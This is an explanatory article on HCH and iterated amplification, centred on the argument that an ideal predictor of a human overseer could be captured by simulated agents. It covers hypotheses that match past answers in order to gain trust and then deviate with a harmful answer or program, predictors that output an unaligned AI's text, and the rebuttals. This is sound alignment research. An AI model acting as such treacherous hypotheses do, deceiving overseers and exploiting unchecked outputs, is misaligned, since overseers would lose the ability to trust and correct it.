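# Manipulated predictions of a human overseer in HCH and iterated amplification

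## How a predicted human becomes part of a larger system

HCH and iterated amplification are two closely related proposals in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Both start with an overseer, a human whose judgement the designers trust, and a machine that has learned to predict how the overseer would answer a question. A computer can make many such predictions quickly, and both proposals combine them into one system in the hope that it can solve problems far beyond the overseer's ability while each part still answers as the overseer would.

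Paul Christiano developed HCH and iterated amplification in blog posts in the mid-2010s. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned iterated amplification into a training procedure and tested it on small problems. Much of the later debate concerns the predictor. Some researchers argue that a very strong predictor could come to rely on hypotheses in which simulated agents supply the overseer's answers and can alter them at a moment they choose. That argument depends on how an ideal predictor forms its beliefs.

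### How a strong predictor weighs hypotheses

An inductor is a predictor that uses many hypotheses at once. It assigns each hypothesis a probability, called its weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It multiplies each hypothesis's old weight (its prior) by the probability of the new data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new weight is called the posterior.

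For example, an inductor might have only two hypotheses about an overseer who approves or rejects requests. The "lenient" hypothesis has a prior of 0.2 and says the overseer approves any request with probability 0.9. The "coin-toss" hypothesis has a prior of 0.8 and puts that probability at 0.5. If the overseer approves three requests in a row, the lenient hypothesis scores 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 0.146, and the coin-toss hypothesis scores 0.8 × 0.5³, or 0.1. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 gives weights of about 0.59 and 0.41. The inductor then averages the two hypotheses' predictions by weight, which gives a probability of about 0.74 that the overseer approves the fourth request.

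The weights changed only because the hypotheses gave the approvals different probabilities. If both had given the same probability to each of the three approvals, the ratio between their weights would have stayed at one to four, however many more such approvals followed. Two hypotheses that agree on all past data therefore keep their prior ratio, even if their predictions for future data differ.

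So the prior matters a good deal, and with an open-ended set of hypotheses it is not obvious how to choose one. Ray Solomonoff's proposal, from papers of 1964 and 1978, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. This is the universal prior. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the formal version. For a string of data x,

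M(x) = the sum of 2^(−L(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

M(x) is also the probability that the output of a universal computer, one able to run any program, begins with x when fair coin flips supply its program. To predict the next bit, the inductor compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1. It rules out programs whose output conflicts with the data and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

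The universal prior is an appealing model of a very strong inductor for three reasons. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that it follows Ockham in favouring simple explanations and Epicurus in never discarding a possible one. It is also very general, since any induction problem can be framed as predicting the next item in a sequence, as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* points out. Finally, Solomonoff proved that the inductor's beliefs converge to the true probabilities whenever a computer could calculate them.

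In the simplest case, one of the programs generates the data, and the inductor always predicts the likelier next bit. Each wrong prediction eliminates all the programs that made it, which together held at least half of the remaining weight. The program that generates the data is never eliminated, so if it is L bits long, the remaining weight never falls below 2^(−L). Since the total starts at one or less, it can halve at most L times. The inductor therefore makes at most L errors, however long the sequence is, but the bound does not restrict when they occur.

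No computer can complete this calculation, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell in advance which ones. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, but that choice changes the bounds on prediction error only by a constant. Alignment researchers use the universal prior as an idealized model of a predictor with enormous computing power. Whether trained neural networks behave anything like it is a separate dispute.

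### Predicting an overseer's answers

An inductor can predict a human overseer from a transcript of the questions the overseer has already answered, each followed by its answer, with a new question at the end. The inductor assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a computer can pick the most likely one or draw one at random according to those probabilities. An inductor that answers in the overseer's place this way is called an imitator. One of the imitator's many hypotheses, called the true hypothesis, gives the overseer's real answer to every question, including questions nobody has asked yet. A deviation is an answer by the imitator that the overseer would not have given.

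Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that engineers use this kind of training constantly but rarely call it imitation. For example, image classifiers copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy human translators.

A good imitator also looks safe, for a reason Cohen and Hutter (2025) give in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized such control and then let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes the system toward behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a person's. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts disaster from an advanced imitator should carefully defend every step of the argument.

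That puts the burden of proof in a sensible place. But the argument applies only to an imitator that imitates well, and the evidence that it does is past answers. A hypothesis can fit all of those answers and still differ from the true hypothesis on the next question, in which case only the prior can distinguish the two.

Imitation also limits what a system can do. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes this as a trade-off. A system that pursues a broad goal by any means it can find may far surpass humans, but the goal its designers wrote down may not be what they wanted. Copying humans lowers this risk by keeping the system within the range of known human behaviour, but an imitator of one overseer is, at best, a fast and cheap overseer. Christiano's idea was to get more out of the imitator by using it many times.

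### Humans consulting HCH

HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano first posted the definition in January 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

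A reader commenting on the post asked how the chain ever ends. It never ends if Hugh passes every question on to the machine, but it does if he answers what he can directly and splits everything else into smaller questions. For example, a mathematician in Hugh's place might see how to prove a conjecture from three lemmas and ask the machine to prove each one. The copy who receives the first lemma may need further lemmas. Eventually a copy receives a statement simple enough to prove directly, and each copy returns its proof to whoever asked for it.

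If the questions do not shrink in this way, the definition does not specify a unique system. Another reader suggested an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A system in which every copy returns that answer satisfies the definition. Christiano agreed that designers would have to rule out such solutions and could not count on a method finding the good one by luck.

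A finite tree avoids the difficulty and shows how large the arrangement is. Suppose the tree has six levels below the root, and every human asks exactly ten sub-questions except those on the lowest level, who answer unaided. The root question might be which of two designs for a public transit system is better, an example used by Christiano and colleagues. The human at the root asks ten sub-questions, including what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly. The human who receives the question about cost asks ten more, about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and so on. From the root down, the levels contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 humans, so one answer takes 1,111,111 human calls.

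Each human in the tree sees at most one question and the ten answers that come back. If each call takes an hour, the tree uses about 1.1 million hours of thought, or roughly 550 years of full-time work. The answer could still arrive after seven hours if all the humans on a level worked at the same time.

It is uncertain how much such a tree could achieve. A reader asked Christiano about a taller one, with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day for each person. He guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass along references to material they had not read themselves, but he said most people were less optimistic. The reader was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether hard problems can be split into pieces that one person can handle in a sitting.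 If some problems need an insight that cannot be reached by dividing up the work, the tree will fail at them even if all its members are faithful.

A million copies of the same person aren't available, so a practical version of HCH uses a prediction of that person at each position. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P makes a separate prediction for every human call, using the answers from the level below as input, rather than predicting the output of the whole ideal tree in one step. The finite tree then contains 1,111,111 predicted answers. If a prediction near the bottom deviates from what the human would say, the prediction above it receives the result as an ordinary answer to a sub-question.

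### Rounds of amplification and distillation

Running a tree of that size for every question takes a lot of computation, even with machines in all the positions. Iterated amplification aims at the same result through training, one level at a time. Cotra explains it by comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A neural network proposed moves, and a search procedure ran the network many times to find better moves than the network could find alone. Training then taught the network to propose those better moves directly, which made the next search stronger too.

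In iterated amplification the overseer takes the place of the search procedure. Call the overseer H and the current model A[n]. Amplification lets H answer a question with the help of many calls to A[n]. Distillation trains a new, faster model to give the answers that this combination gives. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round, which *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes in a single line:

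A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The starting model A[0] imitates the overseer working without help. In the 2018 experiments, the model instead began by answering at random, which has nearly the same effect. The human ignores its useless answers, so the first thing the model can learn is how the human answers alone.

Suppose H again asks ten sub-questions each time and distillation loses nothing. A[0] reproduces one human call. A[1] reproduces a human who has consulted A[0] ten times, for a total of 11 human calls. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by ten and adds one.

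| Model | Levels below the root | Human calls that the model stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A[0] | 0 | 1 |
| A[1] | 1 | 11 |
| A[2] | 2 | 111 |
| A[3] | 3 | 1,111 |
| A[4] | 4 | 11,111 |
| A[5] | 5 | 111,111 |
| A[6] | 6 | 1,111,111 |

After six rounds, a single call to A[6] stands in for the whole tree. Nobody has to run the tree itself, because each training example in every round takes one answer from the overseer and ten calls to the previous model.

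*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the limit of this process when distillation works by imitation. Reaching that limit would require a perfect predictor over all possible questions, and so an infinitely large model with infinite data and training time. Real distillation is imperfect. According to Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a round is worth running only when amplification adds more to the system's ability than distillation takes away. A round that meets this condition can still produce a model with harmful mistakes, and the next round builds on those mistakes.

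The procedure that Christiano and colleagues used contains a second prediction of the human, one that is easy to overlook. Four processes run side by side:

1. The overseer H answers some questions with the model's help, and the computer records every sub-question, every sub-answer and the final answer.
2. A separate model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H does at each step.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with the main model to answer a much larger number of questions.
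4. The main model trains on those answers.

The main model thus learns mostly from a team coordinated by H′, which is itself an imitator. This arrangement is meant to save the overseer's time. As the main model changes, so do the sub-answers H would have to react to, so H′ must learn from fresh records throughout training.

The paper's experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network or applying a permutation many times over, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. Amplification solved all five, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. It consulted the algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, far fewer than the tens of millions of examples that ordinary training needed. This is good evidence that the training loop can be stable. However, the experiments did not test whether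 people can split up real problems, as the paper acknowledges, and a hand-written algorithm is far easier to predict than a person.

The researchers could also check the results of those tasks against correct answers, but the method is meant for questions without such answers. AlphaGo Zero learned from who won the game, and a network that proposed bad moves lost. Amplification has no such outside score. The goal exists only in how the overseer divides questions and combines the answers, so when a prediction replaces the overseer, nothing else in the training loop records what the overseer wanted.

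### Training by imitation and training by approval

In distillation, the new model can learn to produce whatever answer the amplified overseer would rate most highly, rather than learning by copying. In his comments on Nguyen's overview, Christiano calls maximizing the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation. People can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written, so a model may learn more from ratings than from examples.

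Training for approval, however, leads to a different system. Hubinger finds that its limit is a tree in which humans alternate with models. Each model is trained to maximize the approval of a human below it in the tree, who judges with the help of an older model that was itself trained to maximize the approval of a human further down. This training rewards any answer that looks good to the human, including one that fools them, whereas imitation rewards such an answer only if the overseer would have given it. If the overseer decides on their own answer first and then rates the model's answer by how close it comes, maximizing approval amounts to imitation and the limit is again HCH.

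The case for trusting HCH rests on the imitation version. In Hubinger's account, the finished system contains only humans, whom the designers can choose and instruct, so whatever steers the system should come from people they trust. With an inductor in each human's position, this holds only as far as its predictions are faithful. This raises the questions of whether something inside the inductor can manipulate its prediction of the human and, if so, what happens to a system that combines a million such predictions or trains each new model on the previous one's answers.

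## The case that predictions of the human can be captured

A captured hypothesis matches the overseer's past answers because agents inside it choose to match them, and its later answers can differ from the overseer's. The universal prior weights a program only by its length, so it doesn't penalize a hypothesis for being extremely slow or for sounding absurd as an account of how one person answers questions. A short program can simulate an entire universe, including whatever evolves there.

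Christiano made the fullest case that such programs matter in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He was writing about predictors in general, but the argument also applies to a predictor of a human overseer. His worry about the problem began with attempts to define a human's judgement mathematically.

### Defining a human by the simplest program

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses ways to define a person's behaviour as the output of the shortest program that reproduces it. That program might describe the whole universe around the person, in which case the definition would not isolate the person. Christiano was more troubled by the possibility that a civilization with far greater resources is simulating the person, because it could then interfere with the simulation and so control the behaviour that the definition picks out.

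The next year, Christiano (2012) precisely defined a goal for an AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His summary post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, describes the basic idea as putting an emulated human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values that person eventually decides on. The emulation would come from a brute-force search for a model that explains brain-imaging data. Christiano thought this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. In the discussion that followed, he noted that an AI that assumed a universal prior over its surroundings might conclude that it lived in a simulation, perhaps one whose makers had perverse motives.

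Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a related attack, in which a distant superintelligence runs many copies of an AI. The AI cannot tell whether it is one of the copies, so it changes its beliefs about who is typing its instructions. The page credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version. Christiano replied that several people had probably understood the issue before he wrote about it. He also thought it was the wrong place to focus while more ordinary failures remained unsolved.

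### From a simple universe to a predicted answer

Suppose an inductor with a universal prior has a transcript of 100,000 questions and the overseer's answers, and must predict the next answer. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which explains Christiano's argument, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The program takes only a few bytes and can produce very rich behaviour. Since running time does not affect a program's weight, such a simulation can run until life evolves and agents with goals spread through much of their universe.

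Some of those agents may study physics until they discover that a short program could generate everything around them. They would then know that their universe has substantial weight in a universal prior, and that their actions could affect what the prior predicts. To serve as a hypothesis, the program also needs an output channel, a rule for reading a string of symbols off the simulated universe. This rule might record the state of one cell at regular intervals. The agents cannot see which rule, if any, applies to them, but they can work out which rules would be shortest and arrange matter in the places those rules would read from, using many possible channels at once.

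The agents also have to decide what to transmit. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a critical blog post, quotes Christiano's answer, which is that the agents search the universes they care about for places where someone uses a universal prior to make important decisions. They prefer versions of the prior that give their own universe a high weight, because these give them the most leverage. They then pick one of these places at random, giving more important ones a higher probability, and transmit the data they expect the predictor there to receive.

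One such place is the computer that predicts the overseer. To target it, the agents simulate the overseer's world and copy out the questions and answers. Agents in most simulated universes will choose other targets or make a copying mistake. The inductor eliminates those hypotheses at the first mismatch, so the ones that remain have reproduced all 100,000 answers exactly.

Christiano supposes that a few agents would keep transmitting accurate answers forever, but that most would eventually distort an answer to get something they want. For example, question 100,001 might ask the overseer to write a program that will run on the designers' servers. The agents transmit a program that serves their own ends. If their hypothesis holds most of the weight, the imitator gives this program as its prediction of the overseer's answer. The inductor eliminates the captured hypothesis when the designers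 later add the overseer's real answer, which contradicts it, to the transcript, but the harmful program may already have run by then.

In this story, the inductor computes what the agents would transmit, and the designers act on the result. No signal travels between universes, and the agents need not exist outside the inductor's computation.

### Comparing the two hypotheses in bits

The captured hypothesis seems to need a great deal of machinery, and one would expect the true hypothesis to be shorter. To see why it might not be, consider four programs that Xu suggests for predicting what a person types:

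1. Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth and read off what the person types.
3. Simulate the universe from its beginning and read off what the person types.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and output what the person types in their simulation.

The third program may well be shorter than the first two, because the universe's initial state is probably much simpler than the state of the Earth or of a brain. But the program must also locate the typing by picking out one planet, one person, one keyboard and a starting time, and then turn physical events into letters. These instructions are called bridge rules, because they connect a description of the physical world to the data that the inductor receives. Christiano notes that even a perfectly natural physical sensor would take many bits to locate, because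 the universe contains so many places to look.

The fourth program replaces the bridge rules with agents who have their own reasons for finding this transcript. Xu compares it with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character of code ten times, except in quoted text. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and tell the computer to execute it. Going through a second universe might save space in the same way that going through ordinary Python does.

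The comparison comes down to one subtraction. Let P be the number of bits needed for our physics and B the number for the bridge rules. Let U be the number needed for the agents' universe, C the number for an output channel they can control, and T the number for their choice of this target. If the agents devote one transmission in a thousand to a given target, for instance, T is about 10 bits. Then

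odds of captured to true = 2^((P + B) − (U + C + T)).

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the sum might work out.

| What the program has to specify | True hypothesis | Captured hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Bridge rules that locate the overseer's answers | 900 bits | none |
| Output channel that the agents can control | none | 90 bits |
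| The agents' choice of this predictor as a target | none | 800 bits |
| Total | 1,200 bits | 1,190 bits |

The captured hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, less than 1% of the total, so it starts with odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, over the true hypothesis. Both hypotheses match all 100,000 recorded answers, so the odds are still 1,024 to 1, and further matching answers would not change them. If these were the only two hypotheses left, the inductor would give the captured one a probability of 99.9%, and would follow it when its predictions first differed from the overseer's answers.

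This is consistent with Solomonoff's guarantee. If a true hypothesis is 1,200 bits long, the inductor makes at most 1,200 errors, however long it runs. The agents need only one error, provided they can choose when it happens.

The saving in the example could come from the agents' focus on important decisions. Bridge rules have to distinguish the overseer's transcript from every other place in the world that a program could describe about as briefly, and almost all of those places are unimportant. The agents consider only the important ones. If one place in 1,024 is important, this saves 10 bits. Christiano once used a figure of one in a quadrillion, which would save about 50. Xu suggests that the agents could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, because the rest use an unsuitable version of the prior, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together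 these factors would save 30 to 40 bits. All of these figures are guesses, and specifying the agents' universe and output channel could easily take more bits than this saves. Christiano agrees that everything depends on such constants.

A program can predict correctly and then turn harmful without extra instructions for the switch. It would need them if a programmer had written the switch into the code, but Xu explains that the code of a captured hypothesis contains only a universe and an output channel. The agents' plan to gain trust and then exploit it arises when the program runs, just as an animal's behaviour arises from physics without a separate law for each animal. The plan therefore adds nothing to the program's length, though Michael Cohen still expects a program that always predicts correctly to be shorter.

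Xu also estimates how many bytes it takes to specify the agents' universe. The rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes in a suitable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life perhaps 8, and an output channel perhaps 2. Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. No one has shown that such a small pattern would produce intelligent life. The estimate also leaves out the bits needed to target one particular overseer, which are by far the largest part of the captured hypothesis in the table above.

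The agents might also arrive too late to control a simple channel. The shortest rule for reading a cell starts at the first moment of the universe, long before life exists. Xu replies, following Christiano, that the true hypothesis has the same difficulty, since the overseer's transcript doesn't begin at the first moment of our universe either. A late starting time adds bits to both programs, but it need not add many, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

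### Attempts to remove the advantage

If the captured hypothesis gains its advantage by shortening the bridge rules, a designer might choose a prior that removes that advantage. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed such a prior in the discussion under Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Kosoy agreed there that a simulation hypothesis can greatly shorten the bridge rules, because it explains why the AI is in a position so suitable for an attack.

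Kosoy's prior first draws a program from the universal prior to serve as the physics. It then draws a random finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, to serve as the bridge rule that converts the program's output into data. The distribution over the number of states makes large machines fairly common. Bridge rules can therefore be long if they are easy to compute, while the physics has to be short but can take a long time to compute. Kosoy hopes that this gives every hypothesis a large allowance for bridge rules, so that agents who shorten them gain almost nothing.

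Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with universes that carry out every possible computation. The physics of such a universe has a very short description, and the bridge rules can then select whichever computation fits the data, so the complexity has only moved from the physics to the bridge rules. Kosoy answered that this move greatly reduces a hypothesis's weight under the new prior, because the chance that a random automaton contains the right selector for an n-bit program is far below 2^(−n), the weight that program would have had as physics.

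They also disagreed about the general strategy, though neither had a proof. Christiano feared that any prior people write down will have some flaw, and that agents inside a hypothesis will find and exploit it. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because a flawed prior favours universes that share its bias. Agents who evolved in such a universe would tend to have the same bias, which would make them worse at predicting ours.

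Christiano doubted that the two hypotheses would be close in length. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he wrote, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That difference is only one part in ten billion, but it gives the treacherous model odds of 2^100, or about 10^30, to one. An equally small difference in favour of the intended model would make the chance of capture negligible. The difference in length also affects how often the system must ask the real overseer to stay safe.

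### Whether the agents could know enough

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different kind of objection. The agents can influence an ideal predictor that uses the universal prior, but they cannot simulate the people who use it, because no computer can calculate the universal prior and the agents live inside a computer program. At most they can study people who use a practical approximation. But a practical predictor has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it will favour programs that run quickly. A program that simulates an entire universe to predict one person is extremely slow, so the agents cannot influence practical predictors.

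One commenter replied that an expert on a government panel of ten can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and can exploit them, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. The agents might likewise need only a rough understanding of the predictor. The post's author was not satisfied, because a small error in a system's model of itself can completely change the system's behaviour, so a good approximation may not be good enough.

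The first half of the objection is weaker than it may seem when the agents are predicting an overseer. Most of their work is predicting the overseer's answers, which come from a human in a physical world, and a program can simulate that world if its physics is computable. The agents need to reason about the prior itself only when they choose their targets, and rough knowledge could be enough for that. The point about speed is harder to answer. An imitator on a real computer could never run the history of a universe, so Christiano's story, taken literally, applies only to an ideal inductor.

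Xu considers two more reasons why the agents might not bother. The first is that simulating other civilizations takes resources the agents could use for things they value at home. Xu answers that the same work could serve many targets, and that agents in universes with abundant computing power would find simpler universes easy to simulate. The second is that agents with opposite aims might cancel each other out. One possible reply is that each extra bit halves a universe's weight, so a single very simple universe may have more influence on a given decision than all the others combined. Another is that a hundred equally powerful civilizations could each take a 1% chance of exerting influence. Each would then have the same expected share of the gains without wasting effort competing. This would avoid conflict among the agents, but the overseer would still get a false answer.

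### A version for predictors with limited computing power

Kosoy gives an argument that does not require the imitator to run whole universes. It concerns an imitator that gives simpler hypotheses more prior weight but can run only those that fit within its available compute. As imitators grow, a faithful model of the overseer's brain may eventually fit, but describing it would take so many bits that its prior weight would be low.

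General knowledge could shorten the description. Many features of human brains have causes that a good scientist could work out, such as evolutionary pressures. The imitator cannot use this knowledge by simulating the world and locating the overseer in it, because the simulation would exceed its compute budget and also need bridge rules. A hypothesis that reasons selectively about the world, as a scientist does, could get much of the benefit with far less computation. Kosoy concludes that the prior heavily penalizes honest imitation relative to hypotheses that are themselves agents and reason better than the imitator's own learning procedure.

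The argument depends heavily on the word "agents", which implies having goals. If a hypothesis could reason this well without goals, the shorter hypothesis might be harmless, and the imitator would simply become a better predictor. Kosoy thinks it could not, because a mathematical theory of learning that Kosoy is developing suggests that reasoning at this level cannot be completely separated from pursuing goals. Someone who does not accept this has little reason to expect capture by this route.

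In the same discussion, another researcher asked whether a preference for fast programs would help. Kosoy was not optimistic, because emulating a brain already takes so much computation that the agent would probably add little to the running time. A penalty strong enough to exclude the agent might also prevent the imitator from learning. Kosoy expects honest imitation to lose out before AI succeeds at any task that requires inferring facts about human brains from knowledge of the wider world, but could not turn this into a concrete milestone.

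### Why the overseer is an attractive target

Agents who look for important predictions would have good reason to choose an imitated overseer, because the overseer's answers guide a powerful system. In the finite tree of HCH, the answer at the root may decide what a company or a government does, and it depends on more than a million predictions of the same person. Agents who control these predictions could choose which ones to alter.

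The overseer's answers are also free text, which can contain arguments, instructions and computer code. By contrast, a predictor of tomorrow's rain gives one number, so someone who controls it can mislead its users only about the weather. Xu's deliberately contrived example of a decision that outside agents would want to manipulate is the choice of which program to write and run next. The agents might even get someone to write a program that brings them into existence in our world. An overseer in iterated amplification may answer questions about which program to write and run.

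Finally, most of the imitated questions never reach the real human. If the designers put 10,000 questions to the overseer and run the finite tree once, the overseer has answered less than 1% as many questions as the imitator. This weakens the penalty for deviating. In ordinary sequence prediction, the inductor checks every prediction against the next item in the data and eliminates a captured hypothesis after one deviation. When nobody records the overseer's real answer, the deviation never conflicts with the data, so the captured hypothesis keeps all its weight and can deviate again on the next unrecorded question.

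In comments on the Arbital page, Christiano distinguished a weak form of the problem, in which an AI makes a few errors and people correct them, from a strong form, in which an AI is so convinced that it lives in a simulation that it makes tens of thousands of them. He considered the strong form a failure of learning, since an AI that has been wrong a hundred times for the same reason ought to notice. Even the weak form worried him, because the errors could occur in every prediction system at once and would last until a human intervened. In a tree of imitated humans, both the correction and the learning depend on someone asking the real overseer.

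Even a designer with practically unlimited computing power would lack a way to make the predictions faithful. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano considered a designer who owns a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The device would remove the main obstacle to calculating the universal prior. He thought that a sufficiently faithful simulation of HCH would then be a plausible path to an aligned AI, and that a method for producing one would be noteworthy. He added that HCH itself is probably not aligned, in which case faithful predictions would not be enough.

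### Honest predictions of an AI in the human's place

An inductor with no captured hypotheses can still produce answers that the overseer would never give, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will record, where the camera is whatever procedure turns events in the world into training data. An imitator's camera is the transcript, which records the text that appears in the space for the overseer's answer. Normally the overseer writes that text. But if an unaligned AI has seized the overseer's computer or deceived the overseer, the AI determines what appears there, and an accurate predictor will predict the AI's text.

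The designers wanted to know what the overseer would write, but the imitator predicted what the transcript would contain. The imitator has no goals of its own in this case and has made no mistake about the world. Acting on its prediction could be as dangerous as taking the AI's advice, to the extent that the imitator can predict what such an AI would write.

This could happen when the designers ask about the future. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model for alignment research from 2050, in the hope of getting decades of progress at once. To answer, the model has to infer a plausible history between now and 2050, and that history may contain powerful AIs with harmful aims. If one of those AIs is the most likely source of research papers in 2050, the model will predict what that AI would write.

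It could also happen without any reference to the future, if the designers ask for something that is very unlikely to exist now. Suppose they start the transcript with the overseer announcing a complete solution to a problem that nobody in the field has been able to solve, and let the imitator continue. The imitator might put the chance that the overseer really solved the problem this week at one in ten billion, and the chance that an unaligned AI secretly produced the solution at one in a billion. Because the transcript already contains the announcement, only the ratio of these chances matters. If there are no other explanations, the imitator should be 10/11, or about 91%, confident that it is predicting an AI. Asking an ordinary question is much safer, because the imitator can predict that the overseer will answer "I don't know".

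### Short parallel calls and long deliberations

The risk from predicted AIs depends heavily on how long the imagined overseer works. Suppose the imitator believes there is a 2% chance each year that an unaligned AI takes over, and that the AI would then control what the overseer writes. If the designers ask what the overseer would conclude after 50 years of thought, the chance that an AI controls the answer is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The finite tree of HCH uses about 550 years of full-time work. If a single overseer did that work from beginning to end, the chance would exceed 99.99%.

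In the tree, each imitated human works for one hour, and every call can start from the same present moment. The chance of a takeover during that hour is about 2.3 in a million. If the computer always picks the most likely answer, a chance this small should never affect the result, unless a question itself makes a takeover seem likely. If the computer draws answers at random according to their predicted probabilities, the 1,111,111 calls will contain two or three AI-controlled answers on average, so random drawing is a poor choice for a large tree. But the other calls still predict the overseer, whereas in a long deliberation everything after the takeover comes from the AI.

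A system that relies on parallel calls can solve only problems that people can divide into one-hour pieces. A long imitated deliberation would not have this limit, so designers might be tempted to use one.

Hubinger and colleagues identify a similar drawback in any method that predicts only the present. Such a method can show only what someone might plausibly do now, even if the predictor is capable of much more. HCH gets around this by combining many ordinary answers, but doing so brings back some of the danger of unlikely requests. A human near the root receives ten answers that may be far better than anything a person could write in an hour. The imitator has to predict how the overseer responds to them, and it may infer that a powerful AI already exists in the overseer's world. Iterated amplification makes these inputs less strange, because the real overseer receives answers from the model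 during training. But then a powerful AI is present, and the imitator has to learn from the transcript that this AI has not taken control.

The designers also have to make sure the imitator treats each question as asked in the present. There is little evidence on how models treat dates, and it comes from old systems. When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for text from the future, it tended to write from the standpoint of a person today. A related model often judged news articles inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and one article could fail with a date of 2050 but pass with a date of 2100. The researchers suggest marking all training text with its true date and source, so that a user can specify both. The designers of an imitator could then date every call to the same hour.

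None of these measures protects against captured hypotheses. Agents who have matched the overseer's answers so far can deviate in a one-hour call as easily as in a long deliberation, and each call in a tree of a million short calls gives them another opportunity.

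## The case that an imitator would stay faithful

Cohen and Hutter argue in a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine* that captured hypotheses would have too little weight to matter. Their basic argument is that an imitator that took total control of humanity and let it die out would be a poor imitator, since no human has ever had such control and very few would accept extinction. They reject six opposing arguments, including Christiano's. They had earlier helped design an imitator that asks the real human when its leading hypotheses disagree, but their argument does not rely on that safeguard.

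The historical record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because no human has ever had the means to take total control. A copy of an ambitious person might do so if it had much greater powers than the person did. The point about extinction is stronger, since it depends on what people would want.

A larger gap is that a disastrous answer might not look disastrous. Christiano's agents do damage by altering a program the overseer writes, and the altered program could look like the overseer's own work. The resulting takeover would look nothing like human behaviour, but it would happen after the imitator had given its answer. The historical argument shows that such an answer would be an error, but whether the imitator would make that error depends on the weights of its hypotheses.

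Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitators. They think that long-term planning agents, trained to be as competent as possible, could well cause human extinction, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. Their argument therefore covers distillation by copying, but not distillation that trains a model to earn the overseer's approval. Keeping a reward-seeking model close to an imitator may not make it safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximize a reward but are penalized for departing from a trusted policy. When that policy is a Bayesian imitator, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

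### Goal-directed parts of an imitator

In Kosoy's version of the capture argument, an imitator with limited computing power comes to rely on a hypothesis that reasons and has goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer a similar argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to. The part of the imitator that decides this would have the goal of predicting accurately, and it might conclude that the best way to reach almost any goal is to take control of humanity and its resources.

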